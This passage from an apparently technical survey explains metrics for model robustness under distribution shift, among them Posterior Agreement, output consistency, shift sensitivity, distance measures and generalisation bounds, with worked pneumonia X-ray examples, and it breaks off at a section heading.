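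For long answers, averaging over tokens can hide an important change. Suppose the model writes a 50-token report in which one token determines the diagnosis. If a rewording completely reverses the model's prediction for that token and leaves the other 49 distributions unchanged, D_T is 1/50 and the score is 0.98. Using a shared reference answer makes the change more likely to be hidden, because the model continues from the original diagnosis in both cases.

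The choice of neighbourhood also affects the score. If distance means the number of edited words, the neighbours of "signs of pneumonia" include "no signs of pneumonia", and a good model should respond very differently to the two. An evaluator also can't try every neighbour of a long prompt, and the largest output change in a sample will tend to make the model look more stable than it is. Maloyan warns that the score also depends on the reference answer and how it is generated, so comparing models requires one fixed protocol. The metric limits the size of the input change but does not divide the output change by it.

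### Posterior Agreement

Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is the wrong basis for a robustness score under covariate shift. They require that the score never rise as the shift gets stronger, and that it depend only on how the model responds to the shift. Accuracy fails the second requirement because it also depends on how well the model does its task.

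Their alternative, *Posterior Agreement* (PA), compares a model's outputs on N original inputs x′ with its outputs on shifted versions x″. For each input, a classifier gives every class k a score F_k, and these scores become probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(β F_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(β Fⱼ(x))

The number β is an *inverse temperature*. At β = 0 every class is equally probable, and as β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the class with the highest score. The overlap of two distributions is Σₖ p(k | x′) p(k | x″), the chance that a random draw from each gives the same class. With K classes,

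PA = max over β ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ ln( K · Σₖ p(k | x′ᵢ) p(k | x″ᵢ) )

This measure ranges from 0 to ln K. All pairs share one β. A high β increases the overlap where the two outputs match, but where they differ it pushes the overlap towards zero, where the logarithm gives a large penalty. The best β balances these two effects.

Take ten pairs of X-rays and two classes, and suppose the model always favours its chosen class by the same margin.

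| Pairs with matching outputs | PA |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.69 (the maximum, ln 2) |
| 9 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.08 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 |

A changed output lowers PA less when the model is less confident in it. If the other class leads by only a tenth of the usual margin on the one shifted image where the model's output changes, PA is 0.59 instead of 0.37, even though the same number of outputs change. Doubling all the model's scores doesn't affect PA, because the best β halves. PA therefore depends on which images the model is more or less confident about, not on its overall level of confidence.

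Carvalho and colleagues first tested PA under adversarial attack on six CIFAR-10 classifiers, five of them defended. They changed each pixel in the attacked test images by up to 8, 16 or 32 of the 255 brightness levels. PA fell as the attacks got stronger and as they attacked more of the 10,000 images. It ranked the models much as the attack failure rate did, except that the undefended model had a high attack failure rate and a low PA. That model stayed confident when the attack fooled it, while the best-defended one became much less confident. They conclude that the attack failure rate overstates the undefended model's robustness. But attacks of this strength usually fool an undefended network on almost every image, so the attack's high failure rate is odd, and the disagreement may partly reflect how they ran it. Under a second attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model,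 the model best defended against the first attack came last.

They also found that the more confident models scored higher when no images were attacked, although the two sets are then identical and every model should get the maximum score. The second requirement failed in this simplest case because the search for β had not finished. A longer search should fix this.

For natural shifts, Carvalho and colleagues used coloured images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, and changed up to five properties in turn: hue, lightness, position, scale and texture. They compared ordinary training with IRM and LISA, two methods designed to ignore such properties. Overall, LISA was the most robust and ordinary training the least. But when only the hue changed, ordinary training had a higher PA than IRM, even though more of its outputs changed. They regard this as a finer distinction that accuracy does not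 capture, though a user who acts on the outputs might consider the higher PA a mistake. When they changed the fifth property, accuracy fell but PA stayed about the same or rose slightly, which is hard to reconcile with the first requirement if more changes mean a stronger shift.

PA worked better for choosing between saved versions of a model. In another experiment, colour was spuriously correlated with the digit shown, with a few exceptions in the training data. In one such setting, among the versions produced by ordinary training, the one with the highest validation accuracy scored 73.1% on a test set with changed images, and the one with the highest PA scored 16.6 points higher. In another setting, choosing by PA lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points. When colour and digit were perfectly correlated in training, choosing by PA made no difference for ordinary training but still helped IRM.

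### The constant classifier

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate their second requirement with a classifier that gives the same output for every input. They call it robust by definition, since no shift can affect its output. A perfect classifier is equally robust in this sense, but measuring accuracy would distinguish the two.

A pneumonia model that always reports "no pneumonia" has a flip rate of zero, an output consistency of 100% and, if its probabilities are constant too, an R_stab of 1 and the maximum PA. These scores are correct as measures of stability, but the model is useless because its output contains no information about the patient.

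A model that is usually wrong can still get a high robustness score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, which gives models a high robustness score if their marks on a question vary little between versions, so a question that a model always gets wrong counts as perfectly stable. On ToRR's financial questions, the smallest Llama 3.1 model was right only 4% of the time but had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 63%. The most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 47% of the time and had a robustness of 59%. An evaluator who has labels can instead report the share of questions that a model gets right in every version, which for the small Llama model could not exceed 4%.

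Consistency is still a reasonable measure, but these limitations make it a poor one to use alone. It helps to report it separately from accuracy, because a developer couldn't tell from a blended score which of the two to fix.

A correct model's outputs should sometimes change. In the earlier example of label shift, 10% of patients have pneumonia at one hospital and 30% at another. The model raises an alarm for 27% of X-rays at the first and 41% at the second, and it should raise more where pneumonia is more common. A monitoring system that compared the overall mix of outputs at the two hospitals would report instability in this model but not in the constant classifier.

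Pairing each input with a version of itself avoids this comparison but leaves part of the problem unsolved. An X-ray that triggers the alarm is about twice as likely to show pneumonia at the second hospital as at the first, so a model that reports probabilities should give the same image different probabilities at the two hospitals. PA is intended for covariate shift, not label shift.

A change to the input may alter how confident a model should be without altering the right answer. Carvalho and colleagues edited film reviews by adding adjectives that reinforced the reviewer's opinion. A sentiment classifier became more confident and performed better on the edited reviews, but PA fell. They present this as evidence that PA and accuracy measure different things. It also means that a low PA can result from a change that helped the model.

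### Does consistency come with accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that consistency generally rises with accuracy. If it always did, there would be little reason to measure it separately. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). They asked every question in 24 ways, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three random-noise settings (one with no noise) and two temperature settings, which control the randomness of the model's answers.

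Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in strict output consistency across models and datasets. On IMDB, where all models were right 95% to 97% of the time, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. On ToRR, which uses a different measure of robustness, the correlation between performance and robustness across datasets was 0.91. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness to rewording comes with mastery of a task and may need less attention from researchers.

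They compare these results with a random baseline, in which a model with accuracy a has the same chance a of answering each version of each question correctly. The chance of being right on all 24 versions is then a²⁴. For IMDB this gives between 33% and 54%, and below an accuracy of about 80% it is practically zero. All the models beat the baseline by a wide margin. But the baseline assumes that every question is equally hard and that success on one wording is independent of success on the next. Any model that is more accurate on some questions than on others will beat it, so beating it is only weak evidence of consistency.

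Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is arithmetic. If a question has one right answer, a model that answers its versions differently must get at least one version wrong. With 24 versions of each question, a model that is right 99% of the time can therefore be inconsistent on at most 24% of questions. Differences between datasets also account for about 87% of the variation in accuracy, with average accuracy ranging from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. The 92.4% figure therefore mainly shows that models are more consistent on easier tasks. Someone choosing between two models for one task needs to know how much models of similar accuracy differ in consistency on that task.

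Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b both scored about 94%, within a point of each other. But the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%, too large a gap to be luck with 100 questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this gap, but consider such differences between models modest compared with the overall trend.

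They also note that they left out closed models from their own experiments because of the cost, and that the pattern may not hold for other tasks or new kinds of model. They add that, because they tested only light prompt changes that preserve meaning, the results may not apply to strong attacks, shifts that change the meaning, or models that use tools.

Models that use tools are the subject of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, who reach a nearly opposite conclusion. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks in several steps. One benchmark required web research and work with files, and the other customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful attempts at task t,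 *outcome consistency* is

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is now the number of tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The formula is designed to separate consistency from accuracy. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task would score 0.04 over many attempts. Five attempts are few, though, and an agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2 by luck.

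Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' results vary more because these models can approach a task in more ways. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but an overall reliability score that includes consistency improved only slightly.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues changed the prompt and compared short answers, while Rabanser and colleagues repeated the same task and compared success or failure after many steps, each of which could go differently. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model is also consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. If two agents are equally accurate, one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because its operator can learn which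 tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues also note that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give varied ideas.

Consistency is by definition a different property from accuracy, and in practice the two differ enough that consistency is worth measuring when models are similarly accurate. When a model gets nearly every answer right on a task, its accuracy limits how inconsistent its outputs can be, but only for versions of the inputs like those in the accuracy test.

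### Reward models on rewritten inputs

High accuracy is less reassuring if it depends on a spurious correlation that breaks when the input is rewritten. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. If the scores depend on wording or layout, the model being trained can learn to exploit that instead of giving better answers.

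Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of changes to the text of RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. Some were ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" after each line of correct computer code and "good" after each line of faulty code. Wu and colleagues mainly checked whether the reward model still scored the better answer higher, since a change such as extra quotation marks might justify a lower score for both answers but should not change their order.

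All ten reward models tested lost accuracy on rewritten versions of the RewardBench benchmark, many to below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the better answer always had its final result in a box, and the worse answer always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The model must have reversed its preference on at least 22% of the pairs, and on more if some wrong preferences became right. Among the seven reward models that give a numerical score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 rewritings.

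Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently and compared it with one trained in the standard way. The table gives both models' accuracy before and after the rewritings.

| Type of question | Standard training | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
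| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made the drop smaller in every row. On safety questions, however, the more consistent model was less accurate both before and after the rewritings, so its smaller drop was no advantage. Wu and colleagues likewise say that a perfectly robust model of low quality would not be useful.

They also tested whether the more consistent reward model led to better answers. A language model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. In other runs, they trained the language model on answers picked this way. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the results from the more consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, even though that reward model was less accurate on all four parts of the original benchmark.

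## How much does the model change for a given amount of shift?

A five-point loss of accuracy is more worrying at a hospital much like the model's own than at one with different scanners and different patients. The measures described so far mostly ignore this difference. *Shift sensitivity* allows for it by dividing the change in a model's output or accuracy by a *distribution discrepancy* D, a number for how far apart the source and target distributions are:

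shift sensitivity = |acc_P − acc_Q| / D(P, Q)

The pneumonia model is right on 95% of images from fixed scanners and 80% of images from portable ones. Its accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the share of fixed-scanner images fell from 90% to 40%. If D is the change in that share, 0.5, the sensitivity is 15 points per unit of shift. At a hospital with 70% fixed-scanner images, D is 0.2 and the loss is 3 points, so the sensitivity is again 15. The loss is smaller there only because the hospital's mix of images is closer to the source's.

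Most shifts are not a change in one known proportion, so an evaluator has to choose how to measure D, and that choice can reverse the result.

### Hampel's definition

The idea that a small change in the data should have a small effect comes from statistics. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, applied it to estimators, which are rules such as the mean or the median that compute a number from a sample. Zähle (2014), in *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples*, writes out a general version of the condition. In simplified form, an estimator T is robust if for every distribution P and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every sample size,

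π(P, Q) ≤ δ  implies  π(T under P, T under Q) ≤ ε

Here "T under P" is the distribution of the estimates computed from samples from P. The *Prokhorov distance* π between P and Q is at most ε if we can turn P into Q while moving at most a fraction ε of the data farther than ε. So the distance is small when every value changes slightly, as with rounding, or when a few values change a lot, as with typing errors.

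Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a fault replaces 1% of them with the value one million. This shifts the distribution by a Prokhorov distance of only 0.01. The median rises from 1 to about 1.013, but the mean rises to about 10,000. No δ can limit the change in the mean, because a smaller share of faulty values can move it just as far if the values are larger. *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026) uses this contrast to argue for reporting medians in simulation studies.

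Hampel's definition differs from shift sensitivity in two ways. It applies to a procedure that computes something from data, whereas an evaluator usually wants the sensitivity of an already trained model. It is also a yes-or-no condition, which an estimator meets if its results change smoothly with the data, however quickly. Shift sensitivity measures the rate of change.

### Three discrepancies

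*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. In the scanner example it is 0.5.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x) / P(x))

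KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions. In the scanner example, KL(Q‖P) is 0.75 and KL(P‖Q) is 0.55. If Q contains any case that is impossible under P, KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

*Wasserstein distance* also takes account of how far apart the cases are. Imagine turning P into Q by moving probability from place to place. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, define the distance through *couplings*, which are complete plans for such a move:

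W(P, Q) = min over couplings of the average of d(x, x′)

Each plan pairs source cases x with target cases x′, and the evaluator chooses the distance d between cases. If d is 1 between any two different cases, Wasserstein distance equals total variation, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes.

Suppose a simplified model receives one number, x, for each X-ray and reports pneumonia when x is above 0. In the source data, x is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the model reports pneumonia for 84.1% of images. A dimmer scanner lowers the mean to 0.5. In a separate case, a software fault blanks one image in ten, and x becomes −9 for those images.

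| | Dimmer scanner | Blank images |
|---|---|---|
| Change in alarm rate | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total variation | 0.197 | 0.1 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.125 | infinite |
| Change per unit of Wasserstein distance | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Change per unit of total variation | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Change per unit of KL divergence | 1.20 | 0 |

The model is more than three times as sensitive to the dimmer scanner as to the blank images when shift is measured by Wasserstein distance, but slightly more sensitive to the blank images when it is measured by total variation. Wasserstein distance increases with how far the data moves, so it is larger for the move to −9 than for a move to −1, which would have changed the output just as much. Total variation depends only on how much of the data changed, and 84% of the blanked images had been alarms. The zero in the last row comes from dividing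 by infinity and does not mean that the fault is harmless.

Total variation and KL divergence have a similar problem with many real shifts. If a new scanner prints a faint mark on every image, and no training image has that mark, the two distributions have no images in common. Kumar and colleagues point out that total variation is 1 in such cases and KL divergence is infinite, however slight the visible difference. Dividing a loss of accuracy by a total variation of 1 leaves the loss unchanged.

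Wasserstein distance is greater for a large mark than for a faint one, but its value depends on the units used. If an evaluator records brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the distance becomes 255 times larger and the sensitivity 255 times smaller, for the same model and images. Sensitivities from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same d. Choosing d is even harder for sets of prompts to a language model.

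### What a distance guarantees

The reason to prefer these distances to an arbitrary index of severity is that they limit how much a model's score can change. Let s(x) be a score for each case, such as 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. If s always lies between 0 and 1, then

|average of s under Q − average of s under P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The change in a score like the alarm rate can't exceed the total variation between the two distributions, so sensitivity measured by total variation is never more than 1. The alarm rate changed by 0.150 where this limit was 0.197, and by 0.084 where it was 0.1. KL divergence gives a similar but looser limit, √(KL/2), because total variation is never larger than that (Pinsker's inequality). For the dimmer scanner, the looser limit is 0.25.

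The limit also holds for accuracy, but only if P and Q describe pairs of inputs and correct answers. A distance between the input distributions alone would miss a change in how doctors diagnose the same images.

Wasserstein distance limits only scores that change gradually. A score is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving a case by a distance d changes its score by at most L · d. In that case,

|average of s under Q − average of s under P| ≤ L · W(P, Q)

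*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) treats total variation and Wasserstein distance as members of one family. Each is the largest change in average between the two distributions, among all scores of a given type. The scores range from 0 to 1 for total variation and are Lipschitz with constant 1 for Wasserstein distance.

The simplified model's alarms are not Lipschitz, because the output jumps at x = 0. About 2.5% of the source images have x between 0 and 0.1. A shift that moves only these to just below 0 changes the alarm rate by 0.025 at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.0013, which is a sensitivity of about 20. Moving only images even closer to the threshold gives a higher sensitivity, and no constant bounds it across all shifts. The alarm rate is still continuous in Hampel's sense, because the total change shrinks to zero as the distance does.

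If the model reports a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) instead of an alarm, its output is Lipschitz with constant 0.25. The average probability can then change by at most 0.125 for the dimmer scanner, and the actual change is 0.095. This guarantee is rarely useful for deep networks because their Lipschitz constants become extremely large, as Kumar and colleagues note.

Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to each input before passing it to the model, which smooths out the jumps. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of Wasserstein distance w changes the average score by at most erf(w / (2√2 · σ)), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as w grows. For the simplified model with σ = 1, any shift of distance 0.5 changes the alarm rate by at most 0.197, and the dimmer scanner changes it by 0.122. The guarantee applies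 to the model with added noise, so its accuracy on source data has to be measured again.

### The worst case over all shifts

A ratio from one shift says little about others of the same size. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, propose a worst-case measure. Their *Fragility Index* is the smallest k for which

average error under Q ≤ τ + k · D(Q, P), for every distribution Q

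where τ is an error level that the evaluator is willing to accept. They measure error on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, as the probability of disease that the model gives the healthy patient minus the probability it gives the sick one. The error is negative if the model puts the two in the right order.

In one of their examples, models G and H both give two sick patients probabilities of 60% and 90%. G gives two healthy patients 20% and 70%, while H gives them 10% and 80%. Both models have an accuracy of 75%, order three of the four pairs correctly and have an average error of −0.3. With KL divergence and τ = 0, G's index is 0.073 and H's is 0.163. The indices differ because G gets its one misordered pair wrong by 0.1, while H gets the same pair wrong by 0.2. A shift with a KL divergence of 0.5 can raise G's average error to at most 0.04 and H's to at most 0.08.

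Cui and colleagues found the same kind of difference between two models trained on 100 simulated cases. Logistic regression and a random forest each ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, but the index was 0.211 for logistic regression and 0.125 for the random forest, because logistic regression more often made wrong predictions with high confidence.

The index depends on the slack in τ, which is how far τ exceeds the average error on the source data. For G and H, τ = 0 gives a slack of 0.3. If the evaluator set τ to −0.3, the slack would be zero and no finite k would work, because under the worst small shifts the error grows faster than in proportion to KL divergence. The KL version also ignores inputs that never occur in the source data, because any shift that contains them has infinite KL divergence and satisfies the inequality automatically. For the blank X-rays, an evaluator would need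 the version based on Wasserstein distance.

### Ben-David and colleagues' bound

A hospital might want to turn a measured distance into a limit on the error it should expect. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, first prove a version with total variation. For a model h that chooses between two classes,

target error ≤ source error + 2 · TV(P, Q) + difference in labelling

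where TV compares the inputs only, and the last term is the average difference between the right answers at the two places. They give two reasons why this is of little use. Total variation cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also counts every difference between the inputs, including those that no model of the kind in question could respond to.

Their improved version considers only a class H of models, such as all linear classifiers. Take any two models in H and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Let Δ be the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. (Ben-David and colleagues work with twice this number.) Then for every model h in H,

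target error ≤ source error + Δ + λ

λ = the smallest value of (source error + target error) that any single model in H achieves

The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. On target data, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most Δ higher on target data than on source data. On source data, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. If h has a source error of 5%, Δ is 10 percentage points and λ is 4%, the target error of h is at most 19%.

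An evaluator can estimate Δ without labels by mixing inputs from both hospitals and training a classifier to tell which hospital each came from. If the best classifier of the right type is wrong on 40% of a balanced mixture, Δ is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it is never wrong, Δ is 1 and the bound is useless. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, so in practice evaluators use a good one instead. This makes the hospitals look more alike than they are, so the calculated bound may be too low.

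λ is different because it includes an error on the target data, and nobody can calculate that without target labels. Suppose two hospitals take identical X-rays but give different diagnoses for 10% of them. Δ is zero. Any single model must be wrong at one hospital or the other on each disputed image, so λ is at least 10%, but nothing in the images reveals this. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, since otherwise no model does well in both places and training on source data alone is hopeless. A small λ is plausible when people agree about the right answers. It remains an assumption, though, and it does the same work here as assuming covariate shift.

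The bound is looser when Δ is estimated from samples. The full theorem then adds an allowance for chance that grows with the flexibility of the models, measured by a number called the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 100, about that of a linear classifier with 100 inputs, and 100,000 images from each hospital, the allowance at 95% confidence is 63 percentage points. With ten million images from each, it is still 7 points. The allowance would be larger for modern networks, which are far more flexible.

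The bound can be used to identify the conditions that make a transfer safe, but it doesn't measure how sensitive a particular model is to shift. Δ and λ are the same for all models in a class, so the model with the lowest source error always has the lowest limit.

### One shift cannot rank models differently

When evaluators test several models on a single target dataset, as they often do, dividing each model's drop by the same distance doesn't change their ranking. In the earlier comparison, model A lost 5 points and model B lost 14. If the distance is 0.5, their sensitivities are 10 and 28 points per unit. If it is 2, they are 2.5 and 7. A looks more robust either way. Like the absolute drop, sensitivity can also favour a weak model that, as Navarro and colleagues put it, "had little to lose".

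Dividing the loss by the distance is useful when the shifts differ in size. Suppose model A loses 5 points at a distance of 0.5 and another model loses 8 points at a distance of 1. Their sensitivities are 10 and 8, so the second model looks more robust despite its larger loss. But this comparison is fair only if losses grow in proportion to the shift, so that the second model would have lost 4 points at half the distance.

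If the target data are a mixture of source data and some other fixed kind of data, the loss of accuracy is exactly proportional to the share of the other kind. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are also proportional to that share, so accuracy falls in proportion to either distance. That is why both hospitals in the scanner example gave the same sensitivity. When every image changes a little more at each step, no such rule applies, and the relationship has to be measured.

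### The robustness slope

Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, built datasets for measuring how much a model changes for a given amount of shift. They used an image generator that turns each point in a space of random codes into a realistic picture. Training images came from one region of the space and test images from regions that overlapped with it less and less. They reduced the overlap by moving the region, enlarging it, or drawing codes that were more spread out. One set of pictures resembled the small images of CIFAR-10 and the other resembled ten ImageNet classes.

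They define the intensity of a shift as the share of the target region that lies outside the training region. Nobody can calculate this from a finite set of images, so they use a *nearest-neighbour distance* instead. For each shifted image, they find the most similar training image, and they average the distances between them:

distance = (1/M) Σ min d(x, y)

where the sum is over the M shifted images x, and the minimum is over all training images y. They then plot each model's loss of accuracy against this distance and fit a straight line. The line's slope is the *robustness slope*. A slope of zero means that accuracy does not change, and a steep negative slope means that it falls quickly.

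On the CIFAR-10 versions, the loss was close to linear in the distance. Friedman and Chowers found this surprising because two pictures of the same object can have very different pixel values. The loss may be close to linear partly because they varied the overlap between regions. A test set that lies partly inside the training region mixes familiar and unfamiliar images, and the average loss on a mixture is linear in the proportion of each.

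All the classifiers lost accuracy, though the shifted pictures looked almost the same to people. Training on randomly altered images made every model lose less accuracy for a given shift, but they still lost around ten points. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference. A ResNet, which is designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, lost less accuracy than models built on weaker assumptions about images.

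One ResNet lost no performance, but it was trained on pictures from the whole space, so the test images were not a shift for it. Its slope is zero only because the distance is measured from the other models' training set. Friedman and Chowers suggest that random alterations may help for a similar reason, by widening the training data so that the same test set is effectively closer. CLIP's training data raised the same problem for effective robustness. Slopes are comparable between models only if the models share a training set.

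The nearest-neighbour distance also fails to detect changes in the proportions of different kinds of input. In the scanner example, every new image still has close neighbours in a large training set, so the distance barely changes even though accuracy falls. Even without a shift, the distance is above zero, because held-out source images differ from their nearest training images.

### Losses that do not follow a line

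In an earlier study, *StaDRe and StaDRo*, Akram, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to forecast the next day's closing share price. They compared the error in successive 70-day periods with the Wasserstein distance between each period's prices and the training prices. For Google's shares, the error rose faster at larger distances. It rose by 108 as the distance grew from 635 to 1,095, or 0.24 per unit, and by 1,003 between distances of 1,331 and 2,431, or 0.91 per unit. Google's share price was climbing, which would increase both the error and the distance. For JP Morgan, one period at a distance of 67 had more than twice the error of another at 79, so distance alone did not determine the error.

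Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) give stronger evidence against a constant rate in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They added random noise to images of handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced levels. They trained many small networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to improve performance on new kinds of data. For each method, they picked the models that did best at noise level 4. The table shows the average accuracy of these models for ordinary training and two of the other methods.

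| Training method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |

The ordinary models lost less than six points per level up to level 4, even assuming they were perfect on clean digits, and then lost 30 points in a single step. A slope fitted to the mild shifts would have missed this drop.

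The ranking of the models also changes. CAD and Mixup are about equal at level 4, but Mixup is ten points ahead at level 6. Across all methods, the models that did best under milder noise were often significantly worse than others under stronger noise. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs altered to simulate poor light. Larger networks narrowed the differences under strong noise but did not remove them.

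To find out why, they compared an ordinary model with a CAD model by highlighting the parts of an image that most affect the output. Both models were highly accurate on clean digits. The ordinary model relied on local details, which strong noise destroys, while the CAD model relied more on the overall shape. Mild noise leaves the details readable, so a test with mild noise cannot distinguish the two models.

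The noise levels only put the shifts in order. Li and colleagues deliberately avoid choosing a distance, because different types of shift may call for different distances, so their results do not give a sensitivity per unit. But no choice of distance could make the curves straight for all models at once. Stretching the scale between levels 4 and 5 would make the fall in accuracy less steep for ordinary training, but also for Mixup, which lost only nine points there. Changing the scale also cannot remove a crossing between two models' accuracy curves.

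Similar crossings appear with realistic images. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to apply 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog or a painted style, at gradually increasing strength. They tested more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images, after filtering out those that no longer showed the right object. In the painted style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other architectures at mild strengths and worse at high ones. In the cartoon style, the architectures ranked in the same order at every strength.

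The shape of the decline also depended on the type of change. Failures increased gradually with snow, but many models failed suddenly at one strength of the cartoon style, perhaps because they began to label the pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. In a smaller test with weather effects, a ResNet-50's accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall only from 2.0. Its measured sensitivity would therefore depend on the strengths tested, ranging from almost zero in mild weather to substantial in severe weather.

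Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several shift strengths instead of one combined number. The resulting curve of accuracy against strength shows the smallest harmful shift, as well as the slope wherever it is meaningful. A single rate of accuracy change per unit of shift is a fair summary only over a range where the evaluator has checked that the curve is roughly straight.

### Measuring shift by human error

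Different kinds of shift are still hard to compare because levels of blur and noise have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose using people's mistakes as the unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich had used AlexNet's errors for a similar purpose, but Xu and colleagues argue that this replaces one arbitrary reference with another.

Their score for a distortion is

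score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on originals) / standard deviation on originals

where the accuracies are those of individual people. Suppose people average a logit of 2.9 on undistorted images (about 95% correct) and 1.4 on blurred ones (about 80%), and the standard deviation on undistorted images is 0.5. The blur then scores −3. Any other distortion with a score of −3 counts as an equally large shift, even if it looks entirely different.

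Xu and colleagues applied this to an existing dataset with 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Four people had classified the images from each combination into 16 categories. The scores fell into four groups, labelled reference, near, far and extreme. People did no better than chance on the extreme group, so these images probably contain too little information to be a useful test.

They used the groups to compare how closely models' mistakes match people's, not how accurate the models are. They counted how often a model and a person failed on the same images and how often they gave the same wrong answer, then divided the result by the agreement between two people. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, were consistently among the most human-like. Convolutional networks, an older design that includes ResNet, made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers in the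 near group but less human-like ones in the far group. Averaging over all shift strengths would have hidden this reversal.

A human scale suits tasks that people do well and shifts that make those tasks harder for them, but not shifts that people hardly notice. In seven of the 65 conditions, people's accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy on undistorted images, and dividing a model's loss by a score near zero would give a very large, meaningless sensitivity. Friedman and Chowers' generated pictures would probably score near zero too, as would X-rays from a hospital whose images have no hooks at the edges, although such shifts can lower a model's accuracy considerably.

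## How large a shift can the model withstand?

A hospital that plots accuracy against the strength of blur can read off the smallest amount that does harm, but only for blur. It may also want a limit that covers changes nobody has tested. Researchers use two measures for this. One is the worst performance over all distributions within a set distance ρ of the source:

worst error(ρ) = max of the average error under Q, over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

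The other starts from an error level r that the hospital would not accept, and looks for the nearest distribution that produces it:

smallest shift(r) = min of D(Q, P), over all Q with average error of at least r

D is a discrepancy such as KL divergence. The two measures describe the same curve of worst error against distance. If the worst error rises steadily with distance and reaches 30% at a distance of 0.2, then 0.2 is also the smallest shift that produces an error of 30%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a few groups the evaluator has listed, whereas these searches cover every permitted distribution.

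### The breakdown point

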